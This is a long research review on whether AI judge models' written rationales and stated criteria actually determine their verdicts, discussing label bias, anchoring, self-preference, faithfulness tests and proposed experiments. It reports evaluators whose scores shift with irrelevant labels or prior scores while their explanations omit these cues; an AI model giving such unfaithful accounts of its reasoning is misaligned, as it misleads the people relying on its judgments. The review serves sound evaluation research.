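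| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity in its rationales, but the ethnicity label hardly affected its choices. Counting mentions of a cue is therefore a poor way to tell whether it affects the model's choices.

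The date may be relevant to a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. An evaluator could defend using the date for that reason, but it would still have to state that it had done so. That defence does not apply to stories. The instructions also asked for the choice before the reason, so the evaluators' written reasons could not have produced their choices.

Those evaluators are old, but cues still affect newer ones. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 152 scores for each combination of evaluator, document and filename. On average, crediting a document to a language model changed its score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

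The averages hide larger effects on individual documents. Compared with filenames that credited rival models, the Claude filename lowered Sonnet's score for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. Because such effects can cancel out, an audit that averaged over many documents could find almost no bias even if the filename had changed most of the scores. Popov asked for scores without explanations, so his experiment shows that the filename still affects scores but not whether current evaluators would mention the filename when explaining them.

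### Labels on paraphrases

Tapwal and colleagues studied cues in more detail with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases by one language model, so neither deserved to win. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

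The researchers used five label conditions:

- **Blind:** neither summary has a label.
- **True:** the labels credit summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional summarising program. (For the paraphrases this is true in name only, since a language model wrote both.)
- **Reversed:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that convey nothing about quality.
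- **Reveal-after:** the evaluator judges with reversed labels, then sees the corrected labels and judges again.

They also compared three ways of judging. In the direct method, the evaluator gives a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criteria-first method, its instructions list accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria to consider. The published instructions still put the verdict before the explanation, so the evaluator reads the criteria first but does not write about them before giving its verdict.

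In the evidence-first method, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, the evaluator first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and may not give a verdict yet. The evaluator then scores each summary using only these notes, which can no longer be changed, and the scores determine the verdict.

Besides changing labels, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. The table gives the range across the five evaluators.

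| | Direct | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts that changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Shift towards the confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
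| Explanations that echoed the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Naming criteria made the evaluators more susceptible to padding and confidence than asking for a direct verdict did. The padding result is especially odd because conciseness was one of the criteria, so the padded summary should have lost marks. Criteria give an evaluator more ways to justify a preference as well as to check it, and an evaluator can apparently treat the extra words as completeness and overlook conciseness.

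### Did the labels cause the changes?

The results for labels are harder to interpret. These are the percentages of direct verdicts that favoured summary 1:

| Evaluator | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

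Tapwal and colleagues treat the rise under true labels as evidence that the labels swayed the evaluators. But if the evaluators favoured the language-model label, reversing the labels should have moved their verdicts towards summary 2. Instead, the verdicts still moved towards summary 1, and for three of the evaluators the two conditions gave identical results. Adding labels of any kind seems to have made these models favour whichever summary came first or had the number 1. The researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries but don't explain what else could have produced this pattern.

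The content of the labels had at most a modest effect. For Gemma, the gap between true and reversed labels was 20 points, or about 10 points either side of the midpoint. For Llama, the gap was 5 points. With the criteria-first method, it was never more than about two points, though labels of either kind greatly increased the preference for summary 1.

The changes of verdict after the correction have a similar problem. Mistral chose summary 1 every time, whether it saw reversed labels or true labels from the start. Yet when it saw reversed labels and then the correction, it abandoned that verdict in 76 percent of cases. It can't simply have been adopting the verdict that the correct labels favour, because it had already given that verdict. Zephyr shows the same pattern. Perhaps both models treated the correction as a sign that they had made a mistake. A control group that judged again without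 a correction, or with a correction to something trivial, would help settle this.

The evidence-first method did much better on these tests, but partly because it usually returned a tie. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, but an evaluator that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly robust, because its verdict would never change. Tapwal and colleagues show that the evaluators almost always preferred a language model's summary to a traditional program's, but they don't say which method of judging produced that result. The evidence-first method needs to be tested on pairs in which one summary is clearly better and the label favours the other.

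A cue can still affect the evidence when the evaluator writes the evidence down before scoring. In the published instructions, the evaluator sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages it quotes. The scores would then match the notes but still be biased. Developers could prevent this by removing the labels, which loses no useful information if the labels are irrelevant. Tone and length are harder to remove, so recording evidence first may be more useful for those cues.

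One of the study's measures of rationalization also looks wrong. It compares the explanations an evaluator wrote with and without labels when its verdict stayed the same:

drift = (1 − similarity) / 2

Similarity is the cosine between numerical representations of the two explanations. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Tapwal and colleagues report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for labels and conclude that the evaluators substantially rewrote their explanations. By their formula, the similarity would be −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should share most of their subject and vocabulary, so a strongly negative similarity is hard to believe. The reported drift for padding and confidence is 0.08 to 0.28, which gives a much more plausible similarity of 0.84 to 0.44. The higher drift figures may come from a different calculation,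 and they are not good evidence that labels changed the explanations.

The study gives no confidence intervals. With 1,000 comparisons, chance could move a percentage by about three points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between 76 and 22 percent. Chance matters more for the padding results, where the ranges for direct and criteria-first verdicts overlap. The claim that criteria increase susceptibility would be fairly weak if it rested on this study alone.

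### Scores from an earlier round

A separate experiment gives that claim some support. Many systems ask an evaluator to score a draft, have a model revise it, and then ask for a new score, sometimes while the evaluator can still see the old one. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number on a later judgment anchoring. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. The estimates were 25 percent after the low number and 45 percent after the high one.

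Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight evaluators score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the instructions described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight evaluators gave lower scores on average than they did without this information, with 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed.

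On one creative-writing task, whether GPT-4.1 saw an earlier score mattered more than what that score was. It had a 93 percent chance of beginning its own score with a 5 when it saw no earlier score, but was practically certain to begin with a 4 when it saw one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. So GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have been pulled towards the earlier number. It may have been reacting to being told that the text had already failed once, which would be reasonable evidence if it were true. The evaluators couldn't have known that the score was random.

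The researchers then tried two remedies on a single summarising task with GPT-4.1.

| Instructions | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier score changed its scores more when it analysed each criterion. The analysis had made it more generous when it judged the text afresh, and the earlier score cancelled this out. With the earlier score in view, its scores were almost identical to those under ordinary instructions, so the analysis didn't make the final score worse, but it didn't protect against the earlier score's influence either.

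The effect also appeared in real work, where GPT-4.1 classified messages for a company that checks marketing campaigns. When the researchers showed it a wrong label as the earlier verdict, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it classified correctly without one. Analysing criteria first did not clearly help. Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts kept overall accuracy the same with and without the wrong label, though this instruction had failed on the summarising task. Kapetanovic and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier scores.

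### Labels that name the author

Evaluators often seem to prefer their own work, perhaps because they recognise its style or because it is better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Without labels, their apparent preference for their own sets mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the sets' quality and each evaluator's strictness.

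The researchers next paired sets that an evaluator had scored about equally, one chosen by the evaluator and one by another model. They described each set to the evaluator sometimes as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while who had actually chosen the set made a difference of only 0.02. All ten evaluators gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six of them both raised scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered scores for sets labeled as another model's.

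The label affected all four criteria:

| Criterion | Effect of the "own" label |
|---|---|
| Originality | +0.53 |
| Dimensionality (how far the ingredients depend on each other) | +0.57 |
| Coherence | +0.29 |
| Tellability (whether the story is worth telling) | +0.32 |

Splitting a verdict into criteria therefore doesn't necessarily keep a cue out, even if the evaluator adds up its scores correctly.

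When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility. The label may have led the evaluators to treat the proposals as bolder, but the researchers did not test this.

### Incomplete rationales and false ones

A rationale that omits a cue may still be right about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers who count unmentioned hints mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. No short text can list everything that influenced a model. In their experiments, at least 80 percent of the reasoning failed the hint test. But other tests, such as deleting the reasoning, showed that much of the same reasoning did affect the answer, including more than half of it for some models.

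Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the single attempts were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts would reach about the same rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89, and someone who reads one of its rationales would still find no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time. For hints in metadata or visual markings, sampling more answers barely increased the chance of a mention.

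Their more important finding is that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model writes. This is another case of selection. So when a label changes a verdict, the stated principle may still have helped produce it.

Suppose an evaluator scores answers for accuracy but secretly adds one point to any answer with an expert's label. Answer A is half a point more accurate than answer B, so A wins by 1.5 points when it has the label, and B wins by 0.5 when the label moves to B. The cue test reveals the label's influence, though accuracy still counted in both verdicts. Now suppose A is two points more accurate. A wins whichever answer has the label, so the test doesn't detect the extra point.

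An evaluator can also pass every cue test because the experimenter never thought to test the cue that influences its judgments. Even testing every irrelevant cue wouldn't show whether the evaluator's stated concern for accuracy affects them. To test that, an experimenter has to change the accuracy of the answers or the criterion itself.

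## Changing the criteria and measuring the change in scores

An experimenter can test whether an evaluator uses the criteria it states by changing the text before the score and keeping the question and answers the same.

| Change | If the verdict stays the same | If the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The evaluator can manage without it | Something about the text mattered, perhaps only its length |
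| Cut it short | The evaluator had settled by then, or the rest was redundant | The later steps mattered |
| Insert an error | The evaluator ignored that step, or spotted the error | It was relying on the text |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording didn't matter | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase altered the meaning |
| Replace it with filler | The content wasn't needed | The content mattered, or the filler confused the evaluator |
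| Swap in another criterion | The criterion has no influence, or both criteria favour the same answer | The criterion has influence, if the change is in the direction it implies |
| Reverse the scale, so that 1 is best | The evaluator follows what the numbers mean | It is partly attached to the numbers themselves |

### Editing the written reasoning

Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it write roughly four sentences of reasoning before each answer. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately.

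In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence and the first model continued from there. One question said that 30 percent of a population own a TV and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model worked out 6 percent, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67.

The effects in the table run from 0, if the answer is the same wherever the cut or mistake falls, towards 1.

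| Questions | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. On logic, it changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy.

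Lanham and colleagues used two more tests to rule out other explanations for why reasoning improves accuracy. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't rise, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra computation. They also had a model reword the start of the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the model wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words. They didn't reword the end because it usually states the answer, which any paraphrase would repeat. If an AI judge's rationale likewise ends with its verdict, such as "so A is clearer", an experimenter should remove that sentence before testing whether the criteria matter.

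On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a capable model can often answer without the written steps. If so, a stronger evaluator's verdicts could depend less on its written reasons. But these models are old, and Fu and colleagues found that models with a separate thinking stage depend on their written reasoning more often than ordinary models do.

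Later versions mostly change how researchers measure the effect. Zaman and Srivastava replace all the reasoning with a single "..." and count it as faithful only if the answer changes. That misses any change in confidence too small to reverse the answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure for cutting:

effect = log Pr(answer, given all the reasoning) − log Pr(answer, given only the reasoning before the cut)

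Suppose an evaluator has a 95 percent chance of choosing A after its full rationale and a 60 percent chance after its first criterion alone. It favours A both times, so comparing only its more likely verdicts shows no change. The finer measure gives a change of log(0.95/0.60), or 0.46.

The choice of error matters too. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tests models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of them misleading. Inserting the line "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 63.7 to 61.1 percent with ordinary reasoning, but from 78.1 to 28.0 percent with a method called CDD. However, the line contains a decision about what to trust as well as a false claim, so the model may have been carrying out the decision. The paper acknowledges a confound here and leaves testing a purely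 factual error to future work. In a test of an evaluator, "answer A leaves out the dose" would be a better insertion than "I prefer B".

### Reading out the verdict before the reasons

An experimenter can remove the reasoning entirely, so that the evaluator gives its verdict before writing any reasons. If this early verdict matches the final one in 95 of 100 cases, the written reasons reversed at most five verdicts, though the evaluator could still be applying the criteria without writing them down. If the two verdicts often differ, writing made a difference, but not necessarily because of the principles.

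*SLMJury* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which small evaluators mark the same work twice, first with a limit of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and then with a limit of 8,192. But the instructions for the quick verdict also tell the evaluator to look only at the final answer, so a difference between the two verdicts could come from the instructions rather than the token limit. Models that always think before answering can't take the quick test, because they use up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict.

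Another approach is to look at the probabilities the model gives to each possible verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports two failed attempts to find out from these probabilities whether evaluators had considered the verdict that the evidence conflicts. When the evaluator had to reply with one letter, the most likely alternatives to its chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other verdicts had log probabilities of −24 to −30, or less than one chance in 20 billion. When the evaluator gave its reasoning first, it had already committed to a verdict there and was only copying it out, so near-certainty at that point doesn't show that it was certain before it began to write. An experimenter who wants the early verdict has to measure the probabilities before the evaluator starts its rationale.

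Researchers can also look for the verdict in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), simple classifiers used the activations of four evaluators just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order of the answers would change it. The paper presents this only as prediction, since the evaluator may not use the information its activations contain.

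*Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 open models, describes a way to find the first layer at which a model's activations match its final verdict. Layers are the stages of computation a model goes through for every token it writes, so a verdict that appears at an early layer may still have come after a page of reasons. To find out whether the evaluator had a verdict before its reasons, researchers would have to measure its activations at the end of the question.

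### Evaluators that follow supplied principles

There is good evidence that an evaluator's scores can follow principles that someone gives it. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator with 8 billion parameters to rank answers by whatever principle the user states, such as favouring plain language without jargon. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. It ordered 81.9 percent of answer pairs correctly, compared with 67.4 percent for a version that never saw the principles, in training or in use.

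Guessing would get 50 percent, so the version without principles achieved more than half of the improvement over chance. The answers came from ten models of differing ability, and the stronger ones probably did well under most principles. So an evaluator that ignored the principle and rewarded general quality would still appear to follow it fairly well on this test.

In a more telling experiment, the researchers changed the principle and kept the answers the same. They used difficult pairs in which an incorrect answer may be longer and better presented than a correct one. The evaluator was right 82.5 percent of the time when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6 percent when told to consider length only if correctness was equal. It did notably worse when told to give length and correctness equal importance. Accuracy therefore moved in the direction the principle's content implied.

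Yu and colleagues were surprised to find that the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could produce worse verdicts than the empty principle "Good responses are preferred". They attribute this to ambiguity, because the first principle names two goals without ranking them. But the evaluator may have been applying the principle as written, since the wrong answers were often the more detailed ones.

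Yu and colleagues also used their evaluator to train another model, with a single principle about refusing dangerous requests gently and offering alternatives. The resulting model refused more helpfully than one they trained with a different evaluator, Skywork. However, the two training runs differed in evaluator as well as principle. Training the model twice with the same evaluator, once with the principle and once with its opposite, would show how much the principle contributed.

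Deleting a supplied standard can also change scores, though it is less clear which part of the standard matters. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six evaluators mark answers to Taiwanese national examinations. For 12 of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria and score levels, then also removed the official answer.

| What the evaluators could see | Reliability | Rise in average score |
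|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 of full marks |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 of full marks |

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. If it were 1, it wouldn't matter which evaluator marked the answers. Without a standard, the evaluators became more generous and less reliable. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and one civics question, both of which they could work out for themselves.

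Removing the criteria alone made no measurable difference, and Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. To establish this, the experiment would also need a condition in which evaluators see the criteria but not the official answer. Either might be enough on its own, in which case removing the criteria would make no difference while the official answer remained, even if the criteria were useful.

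Three of the 12 questions were essays with detailed criteria and no official answer. These were the most similar to the open-ended questions that developers need evaluators for. With or without the criteria, the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another. The essays may have been equally good, or the evaluators may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin says that only human markers could settle this.

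### Where scores stop following the criteria

Reversing a rubric's scale changes only the numbers, not the criteria. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven evaluators ordinary rubrics and reversed ones, in which "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the reversed scores back, so on a five-point scale 1 became 5 and 2 became 4. If an evaluator follows the descriptions, its converted scores should match its scores on the ordinary rubric.

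Evaluators also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers ran the ordinary rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between the two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and the converted reversed run

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B was less robust to the reversal than GPT-5.4, although similar shares of their scores stayed the same (81 and 82 percent). Without the reversal, Gemma repeated its own scores 98 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86 percent. Gemma's deficit, the difference between these two rates, was therefore 0.17, four times as large as GPT-5.4's.

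The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of evaluator and benchmark, and zero in the other. It exceeded 0.02, the researchers' allowance for noise, in 30 of them. Every evaluator had a deficit above 0.02 on at least one benchmark. The deficits tended to be larger for qualities such as coherence and relevance than for a summary's consistency with its source, which the evaluator can check against the text.

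The evaluators still mostly followed the reversed scale. About four in five of Gemma's scores matched after conversion. If Gemma had ignored the reversal, only the 3s would have matched, because a summary that got a 5 would have got another 5, which converts to 1. But passing this test wouldn't show that an evaluator follows the criteria. One with an unstated preference for long answers could pass by giving them 5 on the ordinary scale and 1 on the reversed one. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from both directions, which improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging wouldn't remove that preference.

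A different failure occurs when an evaluator applies several criteria at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* tests for it by adding criteria to a list, removing some, changing their order, and inserting irrelevant ones from other conversations. On medical conversations, judging the criteria together instead of one at a time changed at least one of Qwen3-32B's verdicts for 64 percent of answers. Random variation can't explain these changes, because repeated runs agreed at least 98 percent of the time.

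The figure of 36 percent overstates the problem. The two methods agreed on individual criteria 88.7 percent of the time. If an answer has ten criteria and each independently has that chance of matching, all ten will match only 30 percent of the time. Still, the interference increases with the length of the list. When Qwen3-32B scored scientific answers from 0 to 4, its score on a criterion shifted by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria on the list and 0.36 points with eight.

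Many developers therefore have evaluators judge one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the usual reason, the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression affects every separate mark. Separate verdicts aren't always more accurate, though. With GPT-4.1's verdicts as the standard, Qwen3-8B was 77.3 percent accurate when it judged medical criteria together and 72.9 percent accurate when it judged them separately. Training it to be consistent lowered both figures.

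If an experimenter replaces "kindness" with "brevity" in a list of five criteria, the marks for the other four may change too. This interference complicates any swap test because the change in the total score then includes more than the effect of the new criterion. The experimenter therefore has to record every mark.

Even reversing a single criterion may not reverse the verdict. In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a model wrote the opposite of a medical criterion, and a small evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B, applied both versions to the same answer. The evaluator's verdict reversed for 16.8 percent of one model's answers and 32.2 percent of another's. The paper counts every other case as a failure.

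That is too harsh, because opposite criteria can both be unmet. An answer that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives a wrong dose", so "not met" is the right verdict for both. In the first group of 1,000 answers, 824 got "not met" both times and only 8 got "met" both times. We would expect this if many reversed criteria were like the dose example, but a general reluctance to say "met" would produce the same pattern. Using exact negations, such as "does not give the correct dose", would distinguish between the two explanations.

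The same paper's classifiers, which were given only the criteria, predicted the evaluator's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This may be because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A more worrying possibility is that the evaluator responds to the wording of a criterion instead of checking the answer.

A further experiment tests this by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The evaluator judged the criterion met for 59 percent of the answers meant to satisfy it and 40 percent of those meant to violate it. So the content of the answer affected the verdicts, but only by about 20 percentage points. Some of the answers may have been faulty, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them. The result gives serious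 reason to doubt this evaluator, which is small and old, but not evaluators in general.

### Following a score through the layers

All these tests compare what goes into an evaluator with what comes out. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, looked at the steps in between for two small evaluators, Themis and Prometheus. They took news summaries and had GPT-4o add one error to each, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a wrong tense. They then ran the evaluator on the faulty summary, replaced its activations at one point with those from the correct summary, and measured how much of the original rating came back:

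effect = (patched result − faulty result) / (correct result − faulty result)

An effect of 1 means that restoring this one point fully restores the rating, and 0 means that it makes no difference.

The evaluators have 32 layers. The first few detected the error at the word where it occurred. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, then brought the result to the end of the text, mainly around layers 13 to 15 in Themis. Later layers turned it into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Themis penalized wrong names much more than wrong tenses. Themis was built from an ordinary language model that already did much of this processing, so training it as an evaluator mostly modified existing steps.

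This is good evidence that specific errors influenced the ratings. But the researchers kept only summaries whose rating changed when they added the error, so the results don't show how often the evaluators miss errors. Both evaluators also output only a number, so there were no written reasons to test.

Vasava and Jiang say that the evaluators direct their attention differently depending on the criterion, but they varied the type of error and kept each evaluator's instructions fixed. To test the criterion's effect, they could keep a wrong name in the summary and change the instructions from "judge accuracy" to "judge fluency". If the criterion controls the score, the wrong name should then stop affecting the rating, even if the early layers still encode it.

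Two other studies suggest further tests. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) divides the computation behind a rating into a core that different formats share and a branch that produces the output in a particular format. Some of the errors on reversed scales might therefore arise after the evaluator has judged the answer, when it converts its judgment into a number. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations along which an evaluator's bias concentrates, and manipulates that direction. If suppressing such a bias before the evaluator wrote its principles changed the principles, that would be evidence that the bias had helped determine them.

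### Why obeying a rubric is not enough

An evaluator that faithfully applies a user's rubric may still not use the principles it writes itself. Developers train models to follow instructions, including supplied rubrics. The evaluator's own principles are part of its output, and models can treat instructions and their own output differently. When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 long numbers to add, a hint in the instructions changed its answers, but errors in its own reasoning barely did.

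A supplied principle can also conflict with what the evaluator would otherwise prefer, so the experimenter can see which one determines its choice. An evaluator that writes its own principles after reading the answers can avoid this conflict by writing ones that fit its preference. Suppose it prefers blunt answers. Given the rule "kindness matters most", it may choose the gentle answer. Without that rule, it will write "honesty matters most" and choose the blunt one. The first result shows that the evaluator can follow a principle, but not whether the principle it wrote itself affected its choice.

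Splitting the work into two calls, as in *Support Vector Rubrics*, doesn't remove this difficulty. The second call receives the rubric as supplied text, so a model that follows it is following instructions. In the first call, the model is instructed to outline a strong answer before writing the rubric, so it may write criteria that favour answers like its own.

Few published experiments seem to replace the principles an evaluator writes while judging. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) comes close by comparing handwritten and generated checklists with the same evaluators and texts. It traces differences in strictness to requirements irrelevant to the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replaced models' rubrics with human ones in *RubricBench*, and accuracy rose. In both studies the evaluator worked from a finished list, so neither isolates the effect of principles the evaluator writes while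 judging.

### An experiment on self-written principles

An experiment could start with 200 questions, each with two answers. The evaluator judges each pair ten times in its usual way, writing new principles every time. The experimenter saves the ten sets of principles and deletes any sentence that says which answer is better. The experimenter then restarts the evaluator 20 times from the end of each set, as though it had just written those principles, and records how often it chooses answer A.

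The evaluator reads the same question and answers in every run, so it starts with the same preferences and only the principles differ. If it chooses A about 90 percent of the time after all ten sets, the differences between the sets don't affect its verdicts. If it chooses A 90 percent of the time after some sets and 20 percent after others, its own principles are affecting its verdicts.

An evaluator with a strong preference might write ten sets that all favour A, and the experiment would then have nothing to compare. The experimenter therefore also needs principles that favour B. He can ask the same evaluator to write them, so that the style stays the same, and insert them in the same place. The full set of conditions would be:

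| Principles | Where they appear | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own | In its own text | Baseline |
| The same, reworded | In its own text | Measures the effect of wording |
| From an unrelated question, equally long | In its own text | Measures the effect of length and extra computation |
| Favouring B | In its own text | Measures the effect of content |
| Favouring B | In the user's instructions | Measures obedience to a supplied rubric |

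The main measurement, as in the honesty and kindness example, is the probability that the evaluator chooses A after its own principles minus the probability that it chooses A after principles that favour B, averaged over the questions. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, then 200 questions give a standard error of 0.4/√200, or about 0.03. Comparing the last two rows of the table would show whether the evaluator follows a user's principles more than its own. The experimenter should also check whether the evaluator objects to the inserted principles or changes them before scoring, since it may notice that they don't match what it would have written.

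Even if changing the criteria has a large effect on the scores, a hidden preference may have determined which principles the evaluator wrote. To test for this, the experimenter can add an irrelevant label before the evaluator writes anything. Suppose the evaluator chooses A in 80 percent of runs when A has an expert's label and in 50 percent when B has it, a total effect of 30 percentage points. The experimenter saves the principles from both conditions, removes the labels, and restarts the evaluator from each set. If it now chooses A in 70 percent of runs with the first set and 58 percent with the second, the label has an effect of 12 points through the principles alone. Provided the two effects simply add up, the label produces the other 18 points some other way. The principles would then both help produce the verdicts and help hide the label's influence.

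## Stated weights compared with the weights that fit the scores

These experiments require restarting the evaluator with something changed. Developers who have only a record of its verdicts can still check its stated weights by working out which weights would best reproduce those verdicts. Psychologists call this method policy capturing, or judgment analysis, and have used it to study doctors, students and livestock judges.

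The researcher collects many verdicts from one judge and records the attributes of each item, such as an answer's accuracy and length. Regression then finds the weights that fit best:

verdict = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Each x is an attribute, each b is its fitted weight, and e is whatever the attributes don't explain. In *Noise and SJT*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat the share of variation that the attributes explain as a measure of how consistently the judge uses them. They note that such models have proved useful in hundreds of studies, even though the formula may not match the judge's mental steps.

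### A small example

Suppose an evaluator says that it gives accuracy 80 percent of the weight and length 20 percent. It then compares 400 pairs of answers.

| Answer A is | Pairs | Times the evaluator chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate and longer | 100 | 95 |
| More accurate but shorter | 100 | 40 |
| Less accurate but longer | 100 | 60 |
| Less accurate and shorter | 100 | 5 |

Score each attribute as 1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does. The evaluator chooses A in 67.5 percent of pairs when A is more accurate and in 32.5 percent when it is less accurate. Half the difference, 0.175, is the fitted weight for accuracy. The same calculation for length gives 0.275:

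Pr(chooses A) = 0.5 + 0.175 × accuracy + 0.275 × length

Length therefore has 61 percent of the total weight, not 20.

A researcher can also compare how well the two sets of weights predict verdicts. The stated weights predict that the more accurate answer will always win, which is correct for 270 of the 400 pairs. The fitted weights predict that the longer answer will always win, which is correct for 310. A fair comparison would use new pairs, since the regression fit its weights to these ones. The stated weights are badly wrong but still predict about two-thirds of the verdicts, so a rationale can usually agree with the verdict and still describe the evaluator's priorities poorly.

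Researchers can also use policy capturing to test an evaluator that writes new weights for every question but always picks the blunt answer. They can add bluntness to the list of attributes. If one fixed weight on bluntness predicts the next hundred verdicts, the evaluator is probably choosing its stated weights to suit the blunt answer.

### How well people know their own weights

*Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed research on how people use information in judgments, which already included several hundred studies. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) cites this review as one source for the widely accepted finding that people have relatively poor insight into their own weights. In most studies of this kind, people stated their weights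 directly, for example by dividing 100 points among the attributes, and their answers differed from the fitted weights. They also said they used more attributes than the regression showed.

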